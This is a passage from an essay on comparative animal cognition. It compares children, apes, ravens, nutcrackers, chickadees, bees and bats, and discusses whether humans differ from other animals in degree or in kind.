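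Wobber and colleagues argue that early social skills helped the children improve at everything else. They found that children who passed certain physical tasks had always passed certain social ones, such as looking at the face of an experimenter who teasingly pulled a toy away. The apes showed much less of this pattern. But an easy task will look like a prerequisite for a harder one even if learning the first doesn't help with the second, just as everyone who can run a marathon can also climb stairs. Wobber and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of social skills from that of language, and propose studying children who have no spoken language.

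The children's scores were also more correlated across tasks than the apes' were. Of the 91 pairs of tasks, 38 were significantly correlated in children and five in apes. After correction for the number of comparisons, eight pairs remained significant in children and none in apes. This seems to contradict the 2010 analysis, in which children's abilities were less unified than chimpanzees'. However, the later sample included children aged two, three and four, and the older children did better on nearly every task. That alone would make scores correlate across tasks, even if no child was better all round than others of the same age.

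The children's growing lead is good evidence against the idea that humans differ from apes only in social thinking, but it doesn't explain why the lead grows. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that humans evolved a greater general capacity to store information and pass it between memory, attention and learning. They point to human advantages in simple memory and learning speed, which a theory of special social skills does not predict. They also cite a puzzle box that opened in three stages. Some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned the first one or two stages from others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned all three. On their view, the animals failed at the third stage because it required more information, although the task was just as social as before.

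The 2007 scores do not rule this explanation out. Herrmann and colleagues assumed that more general intelligence would give humans an equal lead on every kind of task, but a fast general learner should pull ahead first on the kinds of task it has practiced most. By two and a half, a child has spent thousands of hours with people who talk and point, and probably very little time pulling in distant objects with sticks. Supporters of the cultural hypothesis can reply that the sanctuary apes also spent years around people and still failed to copy a simple action at age eight. Choosing between the two explanations would require apes and children with comparable social experience, and very few apes, such as Chantek and Erika, have come close to that.

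### From toddlers to adults

In the 2007 study, toddlers and chimpanzees each reliably beat the other on some tasks, so a tester who gave enough weight to sticks, adding and moving cups could rank chimpanzees first. Orangutans did not reliably beat either group on any task. The three groups are therefore related much like the invented minds A, B and C earlier, with two ranked above the third but not against each other. These results are inconsistent with a single scale that places humans above chimpanzees at every age and under every weighting of the tasks.

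The argument about dominance concerns adult humans, who might score at least as well as chimpanzees on every test in this battery. Neither the 2007 study nor the 2014 one tested them, but most adults could follow a cup as it changes places, add small quantities and use a stick, and would probably get nearly everything right. The most likely exception is social learning, because an adult who found a quicker way to the reward than the experimenter's would score no better than the apes.

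If adults outscored apes on every task, that would be weak evidence that humans surpass apes in every ability. Adults find these tasks trivial, so an ape has almost no room to score higher, whatever its talents. To find an ability in which chimpanzees surpass adults, researchers need tasks that are also hard for people, such as the nine-numeral memory task given to the chimpanzee Ayumu.

An adult's scores also depend on what other people have taught them. Boesch reports that speakers of Munduruku and Pirahã, two Amazonian languages without words for numbers beyond five, fail at exact arithmetic with larger quantities. Other humans do such sums easily, so the difference comes from what each culture provides. If much of the difference between a toddler and an adult also comes from culture, then comparing an adult human with an adult chimpanzee measures a culture's accumulated knowledge as well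 as an individual's mind.

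## Specialised minds: crows, food-storing birds, bees and bats

Comparing humans with apes is a weak test of the single-scale view, because the two are close relatives with similar brains and senses and are likely to be good and bad at many of the same things. Birds, insects and bats have evolved separately from us for far longer and live very differently. If any of them beats adult humans at even one mental task, humans are not superior to it in every respect. How much this should count is harder to say, and depends partly on whether the animal can use its skill on new problems.

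### Planning in ravens

Ravens belong to the corvid family, along with crows, jays and nutcrackers. Many corvids hide food, and scrub jays will store a type of food in a place where it will be missing at breakfast the next morning. Sceptics reply that birds that live by hiding food may have evolved a special skill for it without being able to plan anything else. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore gave five hand-raised ravens two tasks that wild ravens do not face.

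In one task, the ravens learned that only a stone of a certain size would release food from an apparatus. The next day they saw the apparatus with food in it but had no stone. An hour later, in a different place, they could take one of four objects, one of which was the stone. The apparatus came back 15 minutes after that. The other task was the same, except that the useful object was a token the ravens could trade with a person for food. Later versions lengthened the delay to 17 hours or put a small treat among the objects. The table shows how often the ravens chose the useful object.

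| Test | Stone | Token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 89% | 99% | 25% |
| 17-hour delay | 94% | 100% | 25% |
| 15-minute delay, with a treat on offer | 74% | 73% | 20% |
| No delay, with a treat on offer | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The ravens always took the treat when no useful object was available, so they did want it. Each bird also chose correctly on its first trial in each task. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan as well as apes do, and reported that the ravens outperformed orangutans, bonobos and especially chimpanzees at bartering.

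The birds may not have been thinking about the future at all. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated the experiments with a model of associative learning, in which an animal learns which things and actions tend to lead to rewards. The model can give value to objects that are not rewarding in themselves. Each time the animal goes from one situation, S, to the next, S′, the learned value of S changes by

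Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)],

where w is learned value, u is inborn value, such as that of food, and α is the speed of learning. Lind set α at 0.2 and the value of the food at 6. If the learned values start at zero, one success makes the apparatus worth 1.2. The next time the raven picks up the stone and goes to the apparatus, the stone gains a fifth of that, or 0.24. With practice both values climb towards 6, and the stone becomes more attractive than a treat worth 2. The simulated raven then passes up the treat without any idea of what will happen in 15 minutes.

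Lind's model reproduced the main pattern of the results, including the drop when the treat appeared and the near-perfect scores when the delay was removed. It underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone, perhaps because the real birds had long experience with people and objects. A simpler model, in which only the immediate reward affects learning, failed completely.

The model also explains why ravens might outscore apes without being better planners. The ravens had 35 practice trades with the token and could learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. The orangutans and bonobos in an earlier experiment had less practice and no chance to learn this beforehand. When Lind gave the simulated animals these different histories, the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, although both used the same learning rule.

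Lind concludes that we cannot rule out associative learning, which leaves open whether ravens plan. The objection applies equally to the ape experiments, so they are no better evidence of planning than the raven experiments.

Experiments with New Caledonian crows, which make and use tools in the wild, are harder to explain by saying that the birds value a single object. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, showed crows one of two kinds of apparatus. Five minutes later the crows chose among five objects, and ten minutes after that they were given access to the apparatus. They chose the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen and ignored tools that had been useful elsewhere. A crow could still learn a rule such as "after this apparatus, take that tool", but it would have to remember the apparatus to apply the rule.

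Crows can also use one tool to get another. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review of bird cognition, describes crows that carried out sequences of up to three steps even though no step was visible from the others. *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (2019) reports that one crow solved such a problem in all 20 trials and another in 16 of 20.

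These crows already use tools, so the tasks suited them. Rooks and ravens provide better evidence of transfer. According to *Development of cognition in corvids* (2026), neither species is known to use tools in the wild, yet both can solve problems with tools in captivity.

### Ravens and apes on the same tests

Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) tested ravens on abilities other than planning in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. They adapted the Primate Cognition Test Battery so that the birds could point at the cups with their beaks. They tested eight hand-raised ravens at 4, 8, 12 and 16 months old, though one dropped out during the second round, and compared them with the chimpanzees and orangutans from the 2007 study.

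The ravens did about as well at four months as at sixteen. They were best with quantities and worst at keeping track of where food was hidden, where they scored clearly below both ape species. Pika and colleagues found them similar to the apes or slightly behind in the other areas.

Eight birds are too few to establish that ravens and apes are equal. On the causal tasks, a chimpanzee's estimated odds of choosing correctly were about 45 per cent higher than a raven's, but the uncertainty range runs from 10 per cent lower to nearly two and a half times as high. Pika and colleagues also report that the gap between species varied significantly with the type of task, but the p-value was 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The ravens were not tested on pulling in food with a stick, the task on which chimpanzees had most clearly beaten children. The people who tested the ravens had also raised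 them, an advantage the apes did not have.

The ravens' weak spatial scores are surprising, since ravens hide food and find it again. Pika and colleagues suggest that the birds may have treated the experimenter as a rival for the food, because ravens steal from one another's stores. If so, the test did not measure their spatial ability.

These results are evidence against ranking animals' intelligence by how closely they are related to us. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, yet ravens pass planning tasks of a kind that monkeys, much closer relatives of apes, fail. But ravens could still rank beside apes or just below them on a single scale. The results would show that no single ranking exists only if the ravens had beaten the apes on some tasks and lost on others, and they did not reliably beat the apes on any group of tasks in this battery. Blackburn,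 Ashton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* that the study also did not look for a general factor.

Brain size cannot provide the ranking either. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, a small fraction of a chimpanzee's, but songbirds pack neurons much more tightly. Pika and colleagues cite evidence that songbird and parrot brains have twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same size. The density is especially high in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that in mammals is mostly cortex. The bird pallium lacks the six layers of the mammalian cortex, but recent anatomical work has found that it is organised similarly. A raven still has only about two billion neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human, but their density helps explain how such a small brain can support complex behaviour.

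### How nutcrackers find their seeds

Clark's nutcracker, a corvid from the mountains of western North America, may have a memory no human can match. A single bird buries up to 33,000 seeds in more than 2,500 places, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *The Bird That Never Forgets*, and lives on them through the winter and spring. It carries up to 95 pine seeds at a time in a pouch under its tongue, sometimes for 22 kilometres.

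Finding the seeds does not prove that the bird remembers where it buried them, because it might smell them, notice disturbed soil or search the sort of place where it usually buries things. Balda and Kamil describe how they excluded these possibilities in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*. They let birds bury seeds in sand-filled holes in the floor of a room, then swept away all signs of digging. In some experiments they controlled which holes were open, so that a habit of choosing certain spots would help less. The nutcrackers still found their seeds far more often than they would have by chance, in one study after 285 days.

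Nutcrackers use the landmarks around a cache to work out where to dig. Stephen Vander Wall showed this by letting them bury seeds in an aviary and then moving the landmarks in one part of it 20 centimetres to the east. The birds dug 20 centimetres too far east in that part, but their error was smaller at its edge, where only some of the nearby landmarks had moved. They were apparently averaging across several landmarks.

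The journalist Susan Milius reports that Balda also gave the birds' task to a graduate student. A month after hiding the seeds, the student recovered roughly half as many caches as a typical bird. One student does not represent all people, and Ayumu's numeral tests showed that people should be allowed to practise before anyone concludes that an animal outperforms them. Even so, nobody has shown that a trained person could bury thousands of seeds and find them months later without markers or notes. Nutcrackers are therefore a better candidate than Ayumu for an animal that beats humans at memory, because a whole species does this every year.

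Balda and Kamil tested whether the skill extends beyond buried seeds by comparing nutcrackers with three jay species that live on the same Arizona mountain. Pinyon jays also depend heavily on stored seeds in winter, while western scrub jays and Mexican jays depend on them less. Nutcrackers and pinyon jays remembered their caches more accurately. They were also better at a task in which the experimenters had hidden the seeds. The birds emptied four holes, left the room for five minutes, and then had to dig in four new holes instead.

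In the most informative tests, a bird saw a red or green spot on a screen and later had to peck the other colour. The nutcrackers and scrub jays did worst, though the differences between species were not statistically significant. The same birds then did an almost identical test in which they had to remember a spot's position instead of its colour, and the nutcrackers did far better than all three jay species. General cleverness, or being at ease in a laboratory, would have helped them in both tests, so this suggests a special strength in spatial memory.

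Tests with pictures fit that explanation. Qadri, Leonard and colleagues taught two nutcrackers whether to respond left or right to each picture in a growing set (*Examination of long-term visual memorization capacity in the Clark's nutcracker*, 2018). The birds could remember a little over 500 pictures, compared with about 800 for pigeons, which do not store food.

Even at remembering places, nutcrackers have limits. Pinyon jays and Mexican jays, which live in flocks, could find seeds they had watched another bird bury, but nutcrackers could not. *A comparison of four corvid species* (Gould-Beierle, 2000) found that pinyon jays and scrub jays beat nutcrackers in a maze that tested memory for both changing and fixed locations. Good spatial memory may therefore be several abilities, and nutcrackers may have only some of them.

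### A code for each cache

Researchers have looked for these memories in the brains of chickadees, small birds that also store food. Captive black-capped chickadees remember their caches for at least four weeks. In 2024 Selmaan Chettih and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a region that birds and mammals need for remembering places, while chickadees hid sunflower seeds under flaps in a small arena. Some neurons fired according to where the bird was. When it hid a seed, an unusual combination of neurons also fired briefly. The combination was different for each cache, and much the same one fired again when the bird took the seed back. The researchers called these patterns barcodes.

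Smulders and Cheng (2025), in *What is the nature of cache memory in Parids?*, note that the barcode seems to return only once the bird has begun to retrieve the seed, not while it is deciding where to go. This looks more like cued recall, in which something present brings back a memory, than free recall, in which the memory comes without a prompt. A chickadee may recognise each hiding place on arrival rather than carry a list of them in mind, and people too are much better at recognising things than at listing them. *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity* (2023) suggests that nutcrackers may rely more on recall, because they fly long distances to their caches and would waste energy searching for a familiar spot, but that they might still use recognition to find the exact place once they are near it.

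A separate code for each event could be useful beyond storing seeds. *Barcode activity in a recurrent network model of the hippocampus* (2026) explores how such codes could link the parts of a memory, such as a place and what the bird left there. Scrub jays seem to remember more than places. They prefer wax worms to peanuts, but in an experiment by Clayton and Dickinson they chose the peanuts when the worms had been buried long enough to rot. They must have remembered what they had buried, where, and roughly how long ago. *Remembering the "when"* (2026) presents computer models of memory that also track time, and tests them on about 20,000 simulated acts of storing food in 1,000 places. A memory system that evolved for food could in principle store other events, but the nutcrackers' colour scores suggest it may not store them equally well.

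### Bees

A honeybee has about a million neurons, far fewer than a raven, but it can tell other bees where to find food. Karl von Frisch worked out the code in the 1940s. A returning forager runs along the vertical honeycomb while waggling her abdomen, then circles back and repeats the run. The angle of the run from vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, so food 40 degrees to the right of the sun produces a run 40 degrees to the right of straight up. The length of the waggle indicates the distance, at very roughly a second per kilometre. Bees also dance for water and new nest sites, but only to indicate where they are.

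In 2005, Joe Riley and colleagues used radar to follow bees that had just attended a dance. When the researchers carried such bees to another starting point, the bees flew the direction and distance they had learned from the dance and arrived at the wrong place. They were following the dance's instructions rather than heading for a place on a mental map. In the same year, Randolf Menzel and colleagues reported that displaced bees could later take direct routes home from unexpected places, which suggested that they had such a map. Critics replied that a bee might manage this by comparing the skyline with remembered views.

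We would expect a forager to navigate well, so better evidence that bees can solve unfamiliar problems comes from a 2001 experiment by Martin Giurfa and colleagues. Each bee saw a colour at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and found sugar in the arm marked with the same colour. After about 60 visits, the researchers replaced the colours with striped patterns, and the bees still tended to choose the one that matched. Bees trained with smells could also apply the rule to colours, which showed that the rule did not depend on the particular stimuli. Other bees learned to choose whichever option was different.

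The bonobos Kanzi and Teco needed about 1,700 trials to learn to match a colour. This does not show that bees are more intelligent than bonobos, because the bees were right only about three-quarters of the time and the task resembled their daily search of coloured flowers for sugar. A simple mechanism might also be enough to pass the test. In 2018 Alex Cope and colleagues built a small model of part of the bee's brain in which neurons respond less to something they have just encountered. The weaker response signals "same", whatever the thing is. As with the ravens, a simple explanation would not mean that the bees lack the ability, but the model shows that an animal could pass a test of abstract relations without anything like human reasoning.

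In 2025 Alexander Davidson and colleagues reported that bumblebees could learn to tell long flashes of light from short ones, though such flashes are of no obvious use to a foraging bee. Bumblebees can also learn a technique from a trained companion that they fail to invent on their own.

### Bats

A bat that hunts by echolocation makes a high-pitched call and judges the distance of an insect by the time the echo takes to return. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so an echo from an insect 1.7 metres away arrives after about a hundredth of a second. In 1973 James Simmons trained bats to choose the nearer of two targets and found that they could detect a difference of about a centimetre, which changes the delay by about 60 millionths of a second.

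Whether a bat beats us at this depends on how we describe the task. Humans cannot match it at catching moths by sound in the dark, although some blind people learn to find their way by clicking their tongues. But people can judge very well by sight which of two nearby objects is closer. The bat's brain has to work out where things are from patterns of sound, much as ours does from patterns of light. Excluding echolocation from intelligence because it is a sense would therefore also exclude a good deal of what human brains do.

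Bats' knowledge of large areas depends less on a special sense. In 2011 Asaf Tsoar and colleagues took Egyptian fruit bats, which see well, 44 kilometres from their cave, and most flew back. In 2020 Sivan Toledo and colleagues published the tracks of 172 wild fruit bats, which often took long shortcuts between fruit trees. Shortcuts are evidence of a mental map because an animal that had only memorised its usual routes could not take them.

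Small insect-eating bats can do something similar with echoes. In 2024 Aya Goldshtein and colleagues moved Kuhl's pipistrelles up to three kilometres within their home valley. Bats with their eyes covered still found their way back, though vision improved their navigation. A pipistrelle can detect only nearby objects by echo, so it must recognise where it is from those objects and know where that place is in relation to its roost.

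Nachum Ulanovsky's group reported in 2025 on neurons that act as a compass in the brains of fruit bats, studied as the bats flew outdoors on a small island off Tanzania. Each neuron fired when the bat's head pointed in a particular direction, and that direction stayed the same all over the island. The bats had not lived there before, so the compass works in places new to them. This is a kind of transfer, but only between navigation problems.

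### Narrow skills or different kinds of intelligence?

The primatologist Frans de Waal draws the strongest conclusion from such cases. In a passage quoted in the blog post *On the absurdity of g*, he argues that each animal's cognition is adapted to its own senses and natural history, and that "instead of a ladder, we are facing an enormous plurality of cognitions". He notes that nutcrackers find thousands of seeds after half a year, while he could not remember where he had parked a few hours earlier. A New Atlantis comment on Kelly's essay argues that it means little to ask whether a dog, a crow or a chimpanzee is more intelligent, because each is equally well adapted to its own way of life.

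Like Kelly's squirrel, the nutcracker shows that humans are not superior to every animal in every respect, but this does not prove that every ranking is meaningless. To prove that, de Waal would have to show either that animals beat us on enough important tasks to make any overall ranking depend on taste, or that there is no sensible way to weight the tasks.

Being well adapted is not enough to define intelligence, since, as Oldenburg and colleagues observe, every species that has survived would then be intelligent. If intelligence means something more specific than success in living, two equally successful species can have different amounts of it.

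The usual reply to de Waal is that these skills are narrow. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person, yet we do not call it more intelligent, because it can do nothing else. On this view, intelligence is the capacity to deal with many kinds of problem, including new ones, so the nutcracker's memory counts for little and humans easily come first.

The reply that these skills are narrow also needs support. A narrow skill should fail when the problem changes, but in experiments the animals' skills transferred to some new problems and not others. Nutcrackers carried their skill from buried seeds to spots on a screen but not to colours. Bees applied a rule about colours to patterns, and ravens managed tools and bartering, which play no part in their normal lives. None of these animals is as limited as a calculator. Their breadth is small by human standards, and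 it evolved in lines far removed from ours.

Defenders of breadth also have to explain how to measure it without just counting the problems that interest people. Humans designed most of the tests in this research, and they chose tasks they could understand and score. Tasks based on echoes, magnetic fields and the positions of seeds would make us look narrower. Humans would probably still do well on them, because we learn so many unfamiliar things, but experiments would have to test that prediction, since it doesn't follow from the definition of intelligence.

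If the defenders succeed, they will have a ranking by breadth, with humans probably at the top. A narrower mind could still do better than a broader one at some tasks. A person would rank above a nutcracker, for example, but would starve if they had to survive the winter by finding the nutcracker's seeds from memory.

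## Whether humans differ from animals in degree or in kind

If humans do rank above nutcrackers and apes by breadth, that might be because they have more of the abilities that other animals have, or because they have some ability that the others lack. Two minds differ in degree if both have an ability and one has more of it, as one person can have a better memory for faces than another. They differ in kind if one has an ability that the other lacks, as bats can echolocate and gorillas cannot. A difference in degree can also produce a difference in kind. Two people whose reach differs by ten centimetres differ only in degree, but only one of them can reach certain shelves.

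Humans could differ from animals in degree or in kind, and along one dimension or many, so there are four possible views. Bostrom's drawing of a mouse, a chimpanzee and Einstein on one line shows a difference of degree along one dimension. Among psychologists, Cantlon and Piantadosi come closest to this view, since they trace human advantages over other primates to a larger amount of one quantity. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, also propose a single cause, but they think it is an ability only humans have. Charles Darwin compared many faculties, including memory, curiosity and reason, and held that humans and animals differ in them by degree. Other researchers propose a patchwork of several abilities unique to humans, perhaps one for grammar and another for detecting cheats. Cantlon and Piantadosi object that a patchwork can explain anything after the fact, because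 its supporters can always add another ability.

### Darwin's claim of continuity

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin wrote that there is "no fundamental difference" between humans and the higher animals in their mental faculties (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). But he still called the difference "enormous", even between the most advanced ape and a person whose language has no number words above four (quoted in Penn, *why are we so odd*, 2011). He thought it would still be "immense" if people had improved an ape as much as they have improved the dog from the wolf.

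Evolution by small steps gives some reason to expect continuity, but does not prove it. The small steps connect humans with their ancestors, not with living chimpanzees. Every other species on the human branch since the two lines split has died out, so humans and chimpanzees could differ in kind even though no child ever differed in kind from its parents. Penn and colleagues accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps but still think Darwin was wrong about living minds.

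### Relations between relations

Penn and colleagues argue that animals can learn relations they perceive directly, such as one cup being larger than another, but that only humans reason about relations between relations. Even preschool children can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, though birds don't look like dogs, nor nests like doghouses. This requires thinking about roles, such as occupant and home, separately from whatever fills them. Penn and colleagues believe that this ability underlies human analogies, logic, explanations by invisible forces, and understanding of other minds, and that neither language nor culture alone can account for it.

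Animals seem to pass a test of exactly this ability. The experimenter shows the animal a sample pair of identical objects, AA, and it has to choose another identical pair, BB, over a mixed pair, CD. If the sample is a mixed pair, EF, the right answer is the mixed pair GH, not JJ. The right answer shares no objects with the sample, so the animal apparently has to match "same" with "same" and "different" with "different". Apes have passed the test with pairs, and baboons and pigeons have passed versions with larger sets of pictures.

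Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass by judging how varied each display looks. Information theory measures variety by entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of the display that each type of picture makes up. Sixteen identical pictures have an entropy of 0 bits, sixteen different ones have 4 bits, and two different ones have only 1 bit. An animal that relies on variety should therefore find sixteen different pictures easy to tell from identical ones, and two different pictures harder.

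Joël Fagot and colleagues found this in 2001 with two baboons and two people. All four learned the task with sixteen pictures. When the researchers cut the sample to two pictures, the people did about as well as before. The baboons did as well as before when the two pictures were the same, but fell to chance when the pictures differed. Two baboons are very few, but Edward Wasserman and colleagues also found that pigeons and baboons told same from different much more easily with sixteen pictures than with two.

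*Darwin's mistake* appeared with comments from other researchers, most of whom vigorously opposed it, according to MindBlog's *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds* (2008). Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, thought that Penn and colleagues might be dismissing animals too quickly. Nobody yet knew which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and animals given the same experiences might develop more of it. Gentner and Christie (2008) agreed that relational ability is central to human intelligence, but argued that it and language strengthen each other. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted*, accepted that animals do not reason about roles as humans do, and asked whether external systems of symbols might explain the difference.

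Some experiments support the critics who stress symbols. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that children under four tend to succeed at relational tasks only when they have a word for the relation, such as "same", and that chimpanzees do better after learning plastic tokens for "same" and "different". If tokens can give a chimpanzee some of this ability, humans may owe much of theirs to words. But words can't be the whole explanation, because training with tokens has not brought any chimpanzee near an adult human's reasoning.

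### More of one quantity

Cantlon and Piantadosi call theories like Penn's "silver bullets". Researchers have proposed grammar, theory of mind, geometry and relational reasoning, among others, as the one change that made humans special, and these cannot all be right. Humans also learn faster and remember more than other primates in simple tasks, so other primates may fail at grammar or analogy only because they lack the memory. Cantlon and Piantadosi propose that the crucial change was an increase in information-processing capacity, which they define as how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time. Before birth, the human cortex produces neurons for longer than that of other primates, and they suggest that evolution could have raised capacity by extending this existing process, without building any new part.

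The theory makes three predictions. If humans have no wholly new ability, other species should have some success at everything that is supposedly unique to humans. If humans have more capacity, they should do better even on simple tests of learning and memory. And small increases in capacity should sometimes produce entirely new abilities.

Apes have had partial success with language. In one project, a child and a bonobo both learned from the age of three months to use a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing from age two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (the smallest units of meaning), while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. But the bonobo understood much longer spoken requests than it produced, and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from the reverse. It had trouble with requests such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which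 Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute to the burden of keeping two objects in mind.

Tool use follows a similar pattern. Chimpanzees use about 20 kinds of tool, more than any other nonhuman species, but animals rarely use one tool to make another. In a common test, the animal has to push food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. Rooks and chimpanzees that have learned to do this can manage a new tube that resembles the old one, but not one that looks quite different. Children of four or five can manage both.

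Cantlon and Piantadosi support the prediction about simple tasks with experiments in which subjects pick the odd one out of three wooden objects. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent correct and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. Wooden objects are arbitrary, so a special adaptation for language or social life should not help much. But being the odd one out is a relation among objects, so Penn and colleagues could claim these results as evidence for their theory.

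Tests of plain memory avoid that problem. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. In a test of memory for lists, pigeons forgot about three times as fast as monkeys, and monkeys three times as fast as people. In a game of finding matching pairs of cards, chimpanzees and macaques struggled to keep track of even four cards, while people could manage twelve. The measured memory limits of apes vary widely with the task, but differences like these are hard to explain by a special human ability to reason about relations.

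However, these figures count trials, pictures and cards, not information per second. Cantlon and Piantadosi admit that capacity is difficult to measure directly, and that the demands may differ between, say, social situations and objects. They write that evolution doubled human capacity, but also cite an estimate that humans have 50 times the memory capacity of baboons. The two figures describe different things, and the gap between them shows that researchers are far from measuring one agreed quantity. Without such a measure, researchers risk explaining every human success by high capacity and then inferring the capacity from the success.

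### A memory for four items

Cantlon and Piantadosi's simplest example of a new ability is recognising the pattern ABAB. A mind that can hold only three items at once sees only ABA or BAB, so it cannot notice that AB has occurred twice. With room for a fourth item, it can compare the two pairs and discover the repetition.

In this example, an animal could predict the sequence by remembering only the last letter, because B always follows A and A always follows B. The pattern ABBA, which they also mention, makes the point better. Suppose the letters change every time, so the animal has to recognise CDDC and EFFE as the same pattern and distinguish them from ABBC, in which the last letter is new. The table shows what is in view at the end of each sequence.

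| Memory | After ABBA | After ABBC |
|---|---|---|
| Last three items | BBA: two the same, then a different one | BBC: two the same, then a different one |
| All four items | First and last are the same | First and last are different |

An animal that can hold only three items in memory can't tell the two patterns apart, however well it reasons, unless it keeps some other record of the first letter. If it can hold four, it can tell them apart and apply the rule to any new letters. One more item produces an ability that was absent before, so a difference of degree in memory leads to a difference of kind in what the animal can learn.

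Cantlon and Piantadosi also used a computer model that searches for a rule shorter than the sequence it describes, such as "write ABB three times" instead of a long row of ABBs. Sequences of fewer than four or five items generally had no shorter rule, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. The exact threshold depends on which operations the model may use, much as Legg and Hutter's scores depend on the choice of reference machine.

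A theorem about computers gives weaker support. A machine with a fixed memory cannot always check whether a row of As is followed by the same number of Bs, because a long enough row has more As than it can count. The theorem shows that a computer whose memory grows too slowly as its input gets longer can recognise only patterns that a fixed memory could handle. But neither a human brain nor a monkey's grows to fit a longer sentence. Doubling a machine's fixed memory lets it count higher, but it is still limited to patterns that a fixed memory can handle.

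Childhood may be the best parallel with real minds. Between about three and five, children begin to pass the false-belief test, in which they must say where a person will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that the capacity to handle several relations at once accounts for 80 per cent of the age-related variation in children's scores. This fits the theory but cannot show that capacity is the cause, because children get better at nearly everything at that age. Capacity alone also does not explain why children overtake apes on social tasks first, unless children have had more social practice.

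If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the "modest advantage in general intelligence" that Bostrom attributes to humans could have had very large effects, and a machine with more capacity than a brain might find patterns that no human could. Human capacity is limited enough that most people can't easily follow the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", though it uses only ordinary words and grammar.

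The theory does not establish a single scale for all minds, however. Cantlon and Piantadosi say that the specialised abilities of different species rule out a unitary definition of intelligence, and they make no claim about why individuals of one species differ. Two species with the same capacity could use it in different ways and be good at different things. A nutcracker, for example, is good at remembering places but not colours.

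### Chimpanzees that change their minds

Since 2025, three sets of experiments have tested abilities that some researchers had considered unique to humans. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, studied chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island sanctuary in Uganda. Food was in one of two boxes. A chimpanzee got a clue pointing to one box and chose, then got a clue pointing to the other and chose again.

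A rational chooser should switch only if the new clue is stronger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rattle from the left box makes it four times as likely as the right one to hold the food, and that a glimpse of food in the right box makes that box fifty times as likely as the left. Together the clues favour the right box by 50 to 4, whichever comes first. A chimpanzee that hears the rattle first should switch to the right box after the glimpse, and one that gets the glimpse first should stay with the right box after the rattle.

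The chimpanzees followed this pattern. In the first experiment, the strong clue was the sight of food through a pane and the weak one was a rattle. In the second, the rattle was the strong clue and traces of food behind a box were the weak one, according to Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025). A chimpanzee that always trusted its eyes over its ears could not succeed in both. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), the summary of a talk on the research, reports that 15 chimpanzees took part and switched more often when the weak clue came first. In each experiment, a difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand.

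An animal could do all this by following whichever cue attracts it most, without thinking about evidence. A later experiment with 22 chimpanzees makes that explanation less likely. After a chimpanzee had chosen a box because it rattled, the experimenter took out either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after seeing the stone. Neither object is food, so simply avoiding a box with rubbish in it would not explain the difference. The chimpanzees seem to have connected the stone with the earlier noise and trusted the noise less. In the Live Science article *Chimps 'think about thinking' in order to weigh evidence*, Cathal O'Madagain, a cognitive scientist who was not involved in the study, said this showed a kind of rationality that the first two experiments did not.

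The result challenges Penn and colleagues' view, because the stone matters only in relation to another piece of evidence. They could reply that the chimpanzees had learned from experience that stones rattle, and needed no general idea of evidence. Schleihauf places the remaining difference elsewhere, telling Scientific American for *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that humans are special because "We give and ask for reasons".

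### Kanzi's pretend juice

Bastos and Krupenye (2026), in *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo*, tested whether Kanzi could keep track of things that were not there. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty, transparent cups, then pretended to pour the juice from one cup back into the jug, and asked, "Where's the juice?" Kanzi got no reward or correction on these trials. A blog post on the study, *Chimps engage with pretend objects, suggesting they have imagination* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026), gives the scores.

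| Test | Correct or expected choice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend juice | The cup not "emptied" | 34 of 50 |
| Real against pretend juice | The real juice | 14 of 18 |
| Pretend grapes | The jar not "emptied" | 31 of 45 |

Kanzi chose correctly on 34 of the 50 pretence trials, or 68 per cent. Someone guessing would do that well only about once in 130 attempts. Kanzi found pretence much harder than pointing to real juice, which he did correctly 18 times out of 18. If he guessed whenever he lost track, he kept track on only 36 per cent of the pretence trials.

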